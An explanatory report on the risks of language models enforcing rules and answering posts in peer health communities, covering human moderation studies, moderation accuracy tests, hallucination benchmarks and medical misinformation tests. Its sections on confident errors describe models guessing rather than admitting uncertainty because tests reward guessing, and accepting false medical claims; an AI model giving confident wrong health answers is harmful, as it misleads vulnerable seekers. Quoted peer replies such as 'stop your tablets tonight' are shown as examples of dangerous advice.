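# Risks of using language models as moderators and responders in peer health support communities

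## What are peer health communities, and where do language models enter them?

A peer health community is an online group whose members share a health problem, or care for someone who has it, and support one another. Some of these groups are on large platforms such as Reddit and Facebook, while charities, health services and companies host others on their own sites. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) distinguishes doctor-led communities, where licensed professionals write or moderate the content, from peer-led ones, where lay members share their own experiences. What these members share can help a great deal with a chronic illness, but it may also depart from clinical guidelines.

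Health conversations on Reddit drew more than 36 billion views in a year, according to company figures that Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit offers insights from its Health Summit event*. Reddit presented the figures at an event aimed partly at health marketers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used in peer health communities to apply rules, answer questions, summarize old threads, help members write and look for people in danger.

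### One thread, from post to moderation

Suppose a member of a community for people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, posts shortly before midnight. She writes that she is three weeks into a course of steroids, cannot sleep and has just shouted at her son, and she asks whether this will pass. She is the seeker, the member who posts to ask for advice, information or comfort. By morning she has four replies. One man writes that his sleep came back when the course ended, and that his nurse had moved his tablets to the morning. A woman tells her she is not a bad mother. A third member says he stopped his tablets and tells her to stop hers tonight. The fourth reply links to a shop selling a herbal cure.

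Readers vote the man's reply to the top, but many also vote for the advice to stop taking steroids, which is confidently worded. At eight o'clock a moderator, a volunteer with the same disease, deletes the shop link and hides the advice. She comments that stopping steroids suddenly can be dangerous and that the seeker should ring her clinic before changing anything. She then writes privately to the member who gave the advice to explain why she hid it.

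The thread contains the two kinds of help that are most common online, informational and emotional support. *Associations Between Support-Seekers' Cross-Community Interactions and Their Engagement with Received Comments* (2026) defines informational support as advice and facts, and emotional support as empathy, care, encouragement and understanding. *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support* (2026) summarises a widely used older scheme that adds network support (a sense of belonging), esteem support (confirming someone's worth) and tangible support (practical help such as a lift to hospital), but these are less common online. Real replies mix these kinds of support. For example, "Mine came back when the course ended" is both a fact about one man's steroids and a reason to hope.

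The moderator was applying written rules. In *A Typology of Moderator Practices and Community Guidelines*, Charles, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2026) reviewed documents on 52 online mental health communities and found that such rules differ a lot between communities. Twenty communities had rules about posts on suicide, 24 about links to other sites, and 14 about alcohol, medicines and other drugs. Some permit harm reduction, meaning advice that makes a risky behaviour less dangerous for people who have not stopped it, and one other community forbids members to name the drug they take.

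Other norms, the shared expectations about how members should behave, are unwritten. A moderator of a British dementia forum told Talbot and Coulson (2026), in *Exploring the Experiences of Moderators From an Asynchronous Online Dementia Support Forum*, that advice should never sound like "you must"; the accepted way to begin is "in my experience" or "what I found was". Newcomers learn this by reading the forum. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examines whether AI-written support follows a community's norms.

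### What human moderators do

Moderators do more than delete posts. In the review by Charles and colleagues, moderators screened content in all 52 communities and edited or removed it in 38. They also wrote material and started conversations in 23 communities, contacted members or outside agencies about someone's safety in 22, and replied to posts in 16. These counts are probably too low because the review could include only documented practices. It also excluded communities moderated by bots, so the counts cover only human moderators.

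Togetherall is a commercial support platform that employs mental health professionals as moderators. Deng, Rogers and Naslund (2023), in *The Role of Moderators in Facilitating and Encouraging Peer-to-Peer Support*, surveyed 20 of its 44 moderators and interviewed 18 of them in 2021. When a post drew little attention, the moderators asked the community a question about it or reworded it so that people were more likely to answer. They removed names and places, and they steered members who relied on them in private messages back toward the group. If a member was in immediate danger, they passed the case to senior clinicians, who could call the emergency services. They most disliked altering people's stories, especially stories of trauma, and some hid a post and asked a colleague before editing it. The interviews describe the work well but cannot show that it helps, because the researchers spoke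 to no members, and the moderators who volunteered may have been those most comfortable with company policy.

In the British study *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums*, Marshall (2025) studied members of three moderated forums using a realist evaluation, which tests and refines explanations of how a feature triggers a reaction and leads to a result in a particular setting. The study drew on 42 interviews and 504 survey responses. About 56 percent of respondents felt safe to post about their experiences, but 22 percent had felt distressed by posts they read, and 26 percent thought that talking about their mental health there might make them feel worse. The survey was distributed through the forums, so it probably missed people whom a forum had driven away.

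The interviews explain part of the unease. One member, frightened after eating, broke a forum rule by mentioning calories. A moderator's email about it left the member feeling "like I was at school" and, by the member's account, in much worse distress. Some people defended the rule itself, since a ban on discussing weight and food intake protects people with eating disorders. Another interviewee said moderators could enforce such a rule without harm by explaining that the group doesn't post this sort of thing, asking whether the person is all right and offering help. To this interviewee, a moderator who says only "we don't post that here" and deletes the post comes across as "really cold". Marshall concludes that safety depends on sensitive enforcement as well as quick enforcement. An automatic moderator would therefore need to do more than spot forbidden words.

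Moderators also have to know when to stay out. *Insights and Recommendations From Moderators and Community Members* (Jones, Lavelle and colleagues, 2026) reports on CommonGround, a new community for people with long-term physical conditions and, in many cases, low mood. The researchers interviewed 39 members and held a focus group with the five moderators, all clinicians. The moderators noticed that discussion among peers often stopped after a moderator commented. A clinical psychologist on the team wondered whether years of seeing severe distress had made ordinary unhappiness look like an emergency. The moderators intervened less over time, and found that corrections from other members changed minds more effectively than their own. CommonGround was a quiet community, though, its own designers ran the study, and 11 of the 39 interviewees had never logged in.

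None of this measures what happens without moderation, but *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. A developer had closed an app for unmoderated live chats about mental health and, some months later, launched a nearly identical one with a moderator in every room. The moderators were psychology students paid 15 dollars an hour. The study compared 7,079 conversations from the old app with 317 from the new one. An automatic classifier labelled 5.2 percent of users' messages as toxic without moderators and 1.0 percent with them. With moderators, the median user wrote about ten messages per conversation, up from five. Word counts also suggested that language became more positive and future-oriented over the course of a chat, and that this shift was larger in moderated chats.

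The fivefold drop in toxic messages is hard to dismiss, but users were not randomly assigned to the two apps. Moderated chats were also smaller. Sixty percent had at most two participants, compared with 30 percent before, so many may have been closer to a counselling session than to a peer group. Wadden and colleagues found similar results when they compared conversations of equal size. A more serious limitation is that they studied live chat, where a moderator is present as people type, while a forum moderator may arrive eight hours later.

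### Five roles for a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the input and the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a vast body of writing well. They then train it further on example tasks and on ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give replies that raters prefer. An operator can also add material to the input, such as a community's rules or search results. Prediction alone does not check a statement against the facts, so a model can make a confident error, which is a false or unsafe statement with no sign of doubt.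 A model can also use this process to sort posts, by taking a post and a rule as input and outputting "keep" or "remove".

| Role | What the model reads | What it produces | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule enforcer | A new post and the community's rules | A decision to approve, hold or remove, sometimes with a reason | The post's author and the human moderators |
| Public responder | A seeker's post, perhaps with the thread so far | A reply in the thread | Everyone who opens the thread |
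| Summariser of old threads | A question and past posts that a search finds | One condensed answer | The person who asked, who may not be a member |
| Co-writer | A peer's draft and the post it answers | Suggested wording or a full draft | The peer, then the seeker if the peer sends it |
| Crisis detector | New posts, sometimes a member's earlier ones | A score or an alert | Moderators or clinicians |

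Reddit's Rules Hub is an example of rule enforcement, and Reddit Answers is an example of summarising. *PeerPen* (2026) examines co-writing for people who reply in mental health communities. When Deng and colleagues interviewed Togetherall's moderators in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, AI was already helping them find members at risk. Some products fall between the roles. PatientsLikeMe, a network where patients compare experiences, added a generative assistant called Ella, which Vecchione describes as a personal health assistant in *PatientsLikeMe launches AI assistant focused on women's health*. Ella works like a responder, but its replies go to a single user.

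The last column of the table matters most for risk because it shows who can catch a mistake. In the colitis thread, the bad advice was public, so any member could have contradicted it. If a summariser had given the same advice, only the person who asked would have read it. With a co-writer, a human peer at least sees the draft before posting it. When a crisis detector misses a post, there is no output for anyone to notice.

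### The case for using them

Volunteers struggle to fill some gaps in these communities, such as posts that get no answer. An earlier review, from which Marshall took a set of starting theories, held that silence leaves people seeking help feeling ignored and more isolated. How often posts go unanswered varies. In a quit-smoking forum, *Online Social and Professional Support for Smokers Trying to Quit* (2010) counted only 68 unanswered posts among 2,562 first posts, or 2.7 percent, and nearly half of the 68 were replies in someone else's thread. Health educators on that forum wrote 16 percent of the first replies. Averages may also hide a lack of replies to the people who most need them. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), which covers eight conditions on Reddit, raises the possibility that posts about slow-building trouble draw fewer responses than posts close to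 a crisis. It suggests regular check-in threads and a norm of replying to posts with no comments, neither of which requires a language model.

Moderation that relies on goodwill is harder to provide at night. Two of the three forums in Marshall's study were open around the clock, but their moderators typically worked in the daytime. CommonGround's moderators worked about an hour a day, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The charity Mind keeps its Side by Side community open day and night but tells members that it cannot give emergency support there. On the dementia forum, some members threatened suicide outside staff hours, and a volunteer told Talbot and Coulson that at such moments "you feel as if you're on your own".

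One moderator on the same forum recalled that the team had shrunk from about eight to five while membership rose. Some volunteers worked four or five hours a day, much of it dealing with spammers who posted harmless one-word comments before adding a link. Talbot and Coulson interviewed only five people, whose average age was 72, but these five made up almost half of the forum's moderators and hosts.

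These accounts make a good case for help with spam, sorting new posts and watching the forum at night, but a weaker one for having a model write the replies. Some of the dementia moderators worried about AI-written replies even though they were overstretched, and one wanted a policy on AI urgently because its replies show "no personal feelings".

### How to score a detector

Researchers use the same few measures to judge models that remove posts and models that look for crises. For example, if 20 of 1,000 posts come from people who need urgent help, a detector might flag 50 posts, including 15 of those 20. The other 35 flagged posts are false positives, and the five urgent posts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were rightly flagged, here 15 of 50, or 30 percent. Recall is the share of posts needing a flag that got one, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent.

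Accuracy is misleading when urgent posts are rare. This detector is right about 960 of the 1,000 posts, or 96 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent while missing every urgent post. Improving recall also usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If the operator lowers the score at which a post triggers a flag, the detector may find some of the five people it missed, but it will probably raise more false alarms, which someone then has to read. *Moderators' Experiences of the Safety and Effectiveness of Patient Engagement* (2025) quotes a staff member at the charity Asthma + Lung UK who checked automatic spam flags by hand, deciding whether each was correct or "a false positive".

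## What goes wrong when a model enforces a community's rules?

A moderator who wants a language model to enforce a rule writes it in ordinary words, such as "no dosing advice". When a member posts, the software puts the rule and the post into one prompt and asks the model whether the post breaks the rule. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, for example, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) listed a community's rules in the prompt, asked whether the text that followed was prohibited, and told the model to begin its answer with "unsafe" or "safe". Software can read that first word as the verdict and use the probability the model gave that word as a score. It then leaves the post alone, sends it to a queue for a moderator, filters it or removes it. On Reddit, filtering normally hides a post until a moderator approves it, while a post that software only reports to the queue stays visible.

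Older tools match text instead. Reddit's Automod looks for words, phrases and patterns that moderators list in advance. This makes it predictable, since anyone who can read the list can work out why it caught a post. But a filter that looks for "stop" near "tablets" catches both "I'm scared to stop my tablets" and "stop your tablets tonight". Shagun Jhaver, a doctoral student who also moderated on Reddit, and three colleagues interviewed 16 moderators of popular subreddits (Reddit's communities) and found that people still had to correct Automod's mistakes (MIT Technology Review, 2019).

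### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is now trying the newer method on live communities. Its Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators still write the rules and choose what happens to posts that break them. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and can check logs afterwards to see why the tool acted. Reddit tested Rules Hub for some months with moderators from more than 700 communities, then opened it to all newly created communities in August 2026.

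In September, Reddit extended Rules Hub to communities with no Automod settings and to moderators who had signed up for early access, according to the company announcements collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). The collection runs to early November and lists no further expansion. A long-established health community with years of Automod settings will therefore not have the tool unless its moderators signed up. Reddit said in August that Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

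That order of release is cautious but awkward for health groups, because the communities that get the tool by default are new. A month-old group for people coming off a medicine may have one moderator, hardly any old posts to test a rule on, and no settled idea of what it allows.

Moderators have objected to Reddit's plan to replace Automod with Rules Hub. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is one moderator's count for one community, so it cannot stand for the whole site. Reddit said in September that a better model let Rules Hub cover some rules it could not support before, but did not say how many. Another moderator told Reddit to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod,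 but said that migration was still the goal. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit has also promised to leave existing enforcement alone until moderators have helped it to test and prove the replacements.

There is a decent case for replacing parts of the old system. Many communities automatically remove posts from accounts that are new or have little karma, the score that members earn from other people's votes. Reddit, quoted in Social Media Today, calls these rules "invisible barriers" for genuine newcomers. Such a filter can't distinguish a spammer from someone who opens a new account to ask about an illness they are hiding from their family. Scott replies that the same barrier stops people who open new accounts to get around a ban, so lowering it helps only if the AI can tell them from genuine newcomers.

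### One rule and three posts

Suppose the moderators of a community for people reducing or stopping a drug wrote the rule "no dosing advice" to stop members from giving strangers medical instructions. Three replies arrive, and a keyword filter checks them for "dose" and "taper".

| Post | Keyword filter | Cost of removing it | Cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you've had a few weeks off, your old dose could kill you now. Please don't use alone." | Catches it | Someone returning to the drug misses a warning that could save their life | Small in a harm-reduction group, though other groups forbid such talk |
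| "My taper took most of a year, in small steps, with my psychiatrist. The last step was the worst." | Catches it | The writer loses the replies, and others lose an honest account of how hard it was | Someone on a different drug may copy the schedule |
| "You can come down much faster than that. Skip the next two steps." | Misses it | Very small | The seeker may follow it and become seriously ill |

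The filter gets all three posts wrong because the dangerous one is the only one without a drug word in it. A language model should do better, but the posts are hard for it too. All three are about how much of a drug a person takes and how that changes over time. The warning and the instruction both tell the reader what to do, so grammar doesn't distinguish them. The warning is advice about a dose, so it breaks the rule as written, and a model has to consider the rule's purpose to see that it should be allowed. The third post mentions "steps", which could mean many things, so a model that sees the reply without the rest of the thread has to guess.

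The right answers also depend on the community, because a group that permits harm reduction may welcome the same warning that another group forbids.

These harms determine how probable a violation should be before the software removes a post. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up when *p* times the harm of leaving up a bad post is larger than (1 − *p*) times the harm of removing a good one. If a moderator thinks a missed instruction is nine times as bad as a lost story, removal makes sense once *p* passes 10 percent. Among posts just above that threshold, the community would lose about nine good ones for each bad one it caught. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are reliable and that all good posts are equally valuable. But the drug warning is worth far more than an ordinary story, so one threshold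 cannot suit the whole rule. The software can leave the decision on doubtful posts to a person, but review takes time, and a warning hidden for review at midnight may stay hidden until morning.

### How accurately do models enforce local rules?

Reddit's rules vary widely. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities. Tests of whether models can enforce such rules usually report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. F1 is high only when both are high. For example, a detector with 30 percent precision and 75 percent recall has an F1 of 0.43.

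Kim and colleagues tested models on comments from 97 large subreddits. Other researchers had collected the comments in 2016 and 2017, checking a day after recording them which ones moderators had removed. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached an average F1 of 0.81 with a separate copy trained on each community's past removals. An unspecified version of ChatGPT reached 0.56 with no information about the community and 0.70 when the prompt named the subreddit. Adding the subreddit's official rules did not help; the score was 0.68.

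That last result looks bad for a tool that works from written rules. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Earlier research had found that about 70 percent of violations involve behavior such as incivility, hate speech and spam, which ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable. For the more specific rules, moderators often apply criteria that nobody could work out from the text. On a fantasy football subreddit, moderators were likely to remove comments with phrases such as "should I use", apparently because of a rule against separate threads about a member's own team. BERT scored 0.82 on that subreddit, while ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given its rules. In a health community, many questions might begin with "should I use".

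Kim and colleagues also grouped phrases that communities treated alike and found a cluster they labelled "boundary-crossing advice", which included "speak to a" and "let it go". One community was much more tolerant of these phrases than the others, and the researchers suspect that this is typical of communities where people seek advice. A classifier trained on general discussion could therefore learn to treat "speak to a doctor" as slightly suspect. Nobody tested that sentence, but the example shows why removals in one kind of community are poor training data for moderating another.

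These scores also overstate how well the models would work on Reddit. The test used equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, while Reddit moderators normally remove only about 5 percent. A model with precision and recall of 0.70 on the balanced test wrongly flags 30 percent of acceptable comments. Among 1,000 ordinary comments, it would flag 35 of the 50 bad ones and 285 of the 950 good ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

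A new community with no past removals to train on may be able to use models trained on other communities. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven small "expert" models, each trained on a different subreddit. For each new comment, the system combined the experts' verdicts, giving more weight to experts whose communities the comment most resembled. A second version used experts in five types of violation. On 30 subreddits that the experts had never seen, the best versions scored 0.72 and 0.67. The paper also tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model from 2024, on the seven original subreddits, where it usually did much worse than small models trained for the purpose. On a strict history forum, GPT-4o scored 0.38 and the best small model scored 0.77.

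Those general models are now old, and the comments come from the same 2016–17 collection. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though both companies have since released successors. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, then gave the models either Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words or examples of earlier decisions. On 1,000 random posts, of which only 27 broke the policy, Gemini 3.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.60 using the policy and 0.59 using examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed nearly all the posts that broke the policy, although it was right about the few it flagged. Examples gave no real advantage over the policy, and running Gemini with them cost 2.7 times as much.

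Gemini's F1 of 0.60 with instructions is a big improvement on 0.22, but it still made many mistakes. Its precision was 0.55 and its recall 0.67, so it found roughly 18 of the 27 bad posts and also flagged about 15 harmless ones. GPT-5.6 had a precision of only 0.31. With so few bad posts in the sample, a handful of different decisions would change these figures noticeably. With full instructions, none of these models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. That is reassuring for official announcements, but it is weak evidence of how the models would treat a member's post about withdrawal.

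In this test, detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, compared with bare definitions, and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The test measured something different from Kim and colleagues' test, whose results it seems to contradict. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts by applying Bluesky's written policy, so a model given the policy had most of what it needed. In the Reddit data, the correct answer was whatever volunteer moderators had done, for reasons they may never have written down. The two tests also used models of different ages. A health community would probably get more from a current model if it wrote out its exceptions, for instance that warnings about lost tolerance may stay, and tested them on old posts, though this will help only as far as the moderators can put their practice into words.

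Ready-made safety filters look like a poor substitute. Llama Guard, a family of Meta models that screens users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, did badly in both studies. The 2024 version scored 0.18 on Kim and colleagues' Reddit comments. On random Bluesky posts, the 2025 version scored 0.14 using its own safety categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44.

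None of these studies was designed to test moderation in health communities. Kim and colleagues name about 20 of their 97 subreddits, and none of those is a health group. Goyal and colleagues trained their experts on seven subreddits covering subjects such as history, anime, politics and science, and their five types of violation include nothing on medical advice. Majumdar and colleagues tested a policy for a whole site, which has a label for self-harm but no local rule like "no dosing advice". They also judged each post without its thread, so their test could not have caught a reply like "skip the next two steps", whose meaning depends on the thread. The scores support using a current model to sort posts for a moderator. They don't show how often the model would misjudge a health community's own rules, and they are too low to justify letting it delete members' posts about illness without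 a moderator seeing them.

Human moderators are also an imperfect standard. When two of Majumdar's co-authors reviewed cases where models disagreed, they reached only fair agreement on which decision was better. For posts that one model labeled rude and another labeled safe, they preferred the same decision just 40 percent of the time. Some apparent model errors are disagreements about the rule. A human team can settle such a case by discussing it, but a model applies one reading of the rule to every post until someone notices.

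### Why misinformation in a personal story is hard to catch

Many health communities forbid false medical claims as well as medical advice. The colitis group member who told a stranger to stop her steroids could instead have written only about himself: "I stopped mine in March and I haven't had a flare since." Every word could be true, but a reader may falsely conclude that stopping the tablets kept him well and would do the same for her. Colitis symptoms often subside for months on their own, so his story is weak evidence for either belief.

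A fact-checking program needs a claim to check, and this post contains only a date and an outcome. A language model could spell out the implied claim and judge that instead. But the same method would turn "my taper took most of a year" into a recommendation that everyone should taper for a year, and the software would then remove an honest account of recovery for advice its author never gave.

Community norms make harmful advice harder for a model to identify. The dementia forum's norm of writing "in my experience" is sensible because it reminds readers that the writer is not a doctor, but it also means that good and bad advice are phrased the same way. A model that treats first-person phrasing as a sign of safety lets harmful stories through, while one that ignores it flags posts that follow the norm.

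A forum can give readers a false impression even if every post is true. If people who stopped their medicine and stayed well keep posting, while those who relapsed leave, stopping will look safer than it is. A model that judges one post at a time won't detect this pattern.

This argument is based on how such posts work, and the moderation tests above don't measure it. Goyal and colleagues put misinformation in one category with spam, solicitation and machine-written content, so a score for that category would not show how well a model recognises a false health story. Majumdar and colleagues left checking posts against outside sources to later research. Removing these stories may also be the wrong response. Corrections from other members worked best on CommonGround, and members can't correct a story that has been removed. A model could instead flag the story for a moderator, who can ask what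 else changed in March.

### What removal may do to a person in distress

The closest evidence comes from human moderation. The member in Marshall's study who received a moderator's email about calories reported feeling much worse afterwards, so enforcing a reasonable rule can hurt someone, at least by their own account. Marshall's interviews cannot establish how often this happens, or whether a removal by software feels worse than one by a person.

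The rest is inference, though some of it is fairly safe. A hidden post gets no replies. An author who doesn't know that software hid it can't tell this from being ignored by everyone, so it carries the same risk of leaving them more isolated. Members who might have noticed that the author was in danger also can't see the post, so wrongly hiding it under a dosing rule can lead them to miss a crisis.

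In October 2026, Reddit started a small test of automatic notices that tell authors when a moderator has removed their post without giving a reason, though the notices don't give one either. According to the announcement reproduced by Releasebot, the test covers only removals by hand and excludes comments and posts that Automod removes. It therefore wouldn't help authors whose posts are removed by an automated rule.

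Software could do better than tired volunteers at explaining removals, since it can attach an explanation to every one at any hour. Goyal and colleagues' system already uses GPT-4o to explain its decisions, but it writes the explanations for moderators. Someone whose post is removed needs a different message, closer to the explanation and offer of help that one of Marshall's interviewees suggested. A model can easily write such a message, but it is much less certain that it would comfort anyone who knows no person wrote it.

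A member whose post is removed may also want to object, and automated enforcement can get in the way of that too. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 artificial comments that mentioned "mod" without criticising anyone. Of 60 classifiers trained on different subreddits' past removals, 16 flagged all 50. This may be because moderators in 16 percent of subreddits had removed more than 90 percent of the real comments containing the word. Rules Hub works from written rules, so it won't necessarily have this problem. But if a community trains a model on its own moderation history, a confused member who posts "Mods, why has my post gone?" could have that post removed too.

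## Are a model's health answers more reliable than those of peers?

Advice from peers can be quite good, at least in the replies that other members rank highest. Takizawa and Bastani (2026) collected 1,065 posts about depression or anxiety from the subreddit r/mentalhealth and the top-ranked reply to each. They used a language model to pick out replies that recommended an action, then checked its choices by hand. This left 327 discussions of anxiety and 243 of depression. They grouped the advice by theme and compared it with guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the World Health Organization and Australian sources.

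Most of the members' advice agreed with the guidelines. The most common suggestion for both conditions was to seek professional help, and members also recommended healthy habits, social contact and ways of managing emotions. Their advice was weaker on complicated relationships and on self-treatment that went beyond the evidence. In crises, it sometimes lacked the urgency or detail that the guidelines call for.

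The study probably overstates slightly how reliable peers are. People seeking help read the whole thread, not just the top reply, and in the colitis example the advice to stop steroids got many votes but wasn't at the top. "See a professional" also agrees with almost any guideline, whether or not it helps the person who asked.

*Accuracy and self correction of information* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) reviewed 4,600 messages sent to an unmoderated breast cancer mailing list between January and April 2005. A general practitioner picked out 32 statements that looked false or misleading, and two other doctors confirmed ten of them. That is about one confirmed error per 460 messages, and most of the ten were unlikely to cause harm.

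This rate is too low to use as a general figure. Many of the messages presumably made no medical claim. The doctors did not count statements phrased as opinions ("I believe that…"), and because only one of them did the first screening, they may have missed some errors. Esquivel and colleagues cite a study of an epilepsy forum in which about 6 percent of posts were inaccurate. In *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, Dhatariya (2006) objected that breast cancer is common and much discussed, and reported seeing far more ignorance about rarer conditions as a hospital specialist, though the letter describes this evidence as anecdotal.

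### How a confident error arises

Suppose a model replies to every post in the colitis community, and its reply to the seeker is that poor sleep and irritability are common on steroids and will pass when the course ends. This is true for most people. But steroids occasionally trigger mania, which can begin with these symptoms, and the seeker has not said whether she has ever had bipolar disorder or whether she feels exhausted or unusually energetic. A nurse would probably ask about both. The man in the thread whose sleep came back did not ask either, but he described only his own case and did not tell her that her symptoms would pass.

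When a post leaves out a fact, a model's reply tends to fit the typical case, because the model writes what its training made likely. Bean, Payne and colleagues give an example in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, from a trial of 2024 models with people living in the UK. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both part of an American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Its wording would not have warned the user that it was guessing the country.

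Asking a question would often have prevented the error, but models are worse at this than clinicians. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric appointments, compared 12 models with eight experts and 14 trainees. The experts scored 4.25 and the best model 3.72 on how well they conducted the interview, which includes gathering information efficiently.

Training can also teach a model to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, blame tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance *q* of being right, guessing scores *q* points on average on such a test, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the model does better by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is above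 zero only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should then answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure if the penalty is one point, or more than 80 percent sure if it is four. Someone asking whether to stop a medicine would want a high penalty.

Peers face a crude penalty for wrong answers, which can embarrass them in front of people they know. They can also scroll past a question they can't answer, while a model set to answer every post can't skip one unless its operator allows it.

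Readers then have little basis for telling a guess from knowledge, since a model usually writes just as fluently when its facts are wrong. One participant in the trial by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Warmth can also mislead readers. Chen and Zhang, in *What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?*, reviewed earlier research and found that many people preferred compassionate answers to more accurate ones. Models easily produce compassionate answers. In *MentalHospital*, the best model scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, while the human experts scored 1.22.

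### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a set of short, difficult factual questions to measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer. Jackson and colleagues, who built the test, tell each model to answer only if it is confident and say that no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it did not attempt.

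The rate varies widely between leading models. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures come from an older version of the question set, so they are not strictly comparable with Google's.

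Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the guessing rate is not enough on its own. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, the highest score of any model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12 percent wrong and left about 9 percent unanswered or partly answered. That makes its guessing rate roughly 57 percent, meaning it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

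The share of questions answered wrongly in the thread is what matters to a seeker, and it equals the share the model doesn't know multiplied by its guessing rate. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 in every 100 hard questions. A hypothetical model that knew only 55 percent of the answers but guessed at Google's rate of 4 percent would give about two wrong answers per 100. It would also say "I don't know" far more often, which may be fine in a health community if a person then answers.

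These figures show how a model behaves near the limits of its knowledge, and they don't give an error rate for health questions. The test covers six subjects, including health, law, business and software, and when Jackson and colleagues launched it, models from three companies led in different subjects. Its questions have exact answers that only an expert would know, such as the number of arteries that cross a particular edge of the male pelvis. Seekers more often ask whether something is normal or will pass, and for many of these questions a model will know the general facts well but not the facts about the person.

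The test conditions also differ from a forum's in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Unlike the tested models, deployed models can often search the web. But the tested models are clearly instructed not to answer when unsure, and an operator who wants every post answered may leave that instruction out.

Models' accuracy on factual questions has improved quickly. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the original test, at 39 percent. Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on a newer version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so the real gain is probably larger than 40 percentage points. A current model can almost certainly recall more medical facts than any one member of a peer community.

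### What health tests find

On medical test cases, models do best when the case is complete and worse when they have to work out what is missing. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. Overall scores, which combined five kinds of clinical reasoning, ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to 0.78 for Grok 4 (2025). The models were worst at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms and better at naming a final diagnosis. Answering a forum post is usually more like listing possible conditions, since the post gives a few symptoms and no test results.

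*MentalHospital* also found that trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2 from 2025, by an average of 27 percentage points on its five objective measures of clinical competence, and that experts beat it by 37. Yet the best models matched or exceeded the experts in subjective ratings of diagnostic rigor and choice of treatment. This may mean that a model's answer can look more careful than the work behind it. The patients were simulated, though, and real ones may tell a doctor or a model different things.

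Clinicians are also a higher standard than peers, so a model that does worse than a psychiatrist may still give better information than a peer. Neither of these tests included forum members.

### Do models repeat false claims from social media?

A model in a health community will constantly read false claims, because members repeat them. In a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, Mahmud Omar and ten colleagues tested how models handle such claims. Doctors chose 140 false health claims from more than 760 posts on two public forums, according to a trade summary, *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*. They also inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, and checked a third set, made up of invented cases. The researchers then asked models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

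The models accepted about 32 percent of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47 percent of those in hospital notes but only 9 percent of those in Reddit posts, a co-leader of the study told Reuters (*Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one discharge note falsely advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

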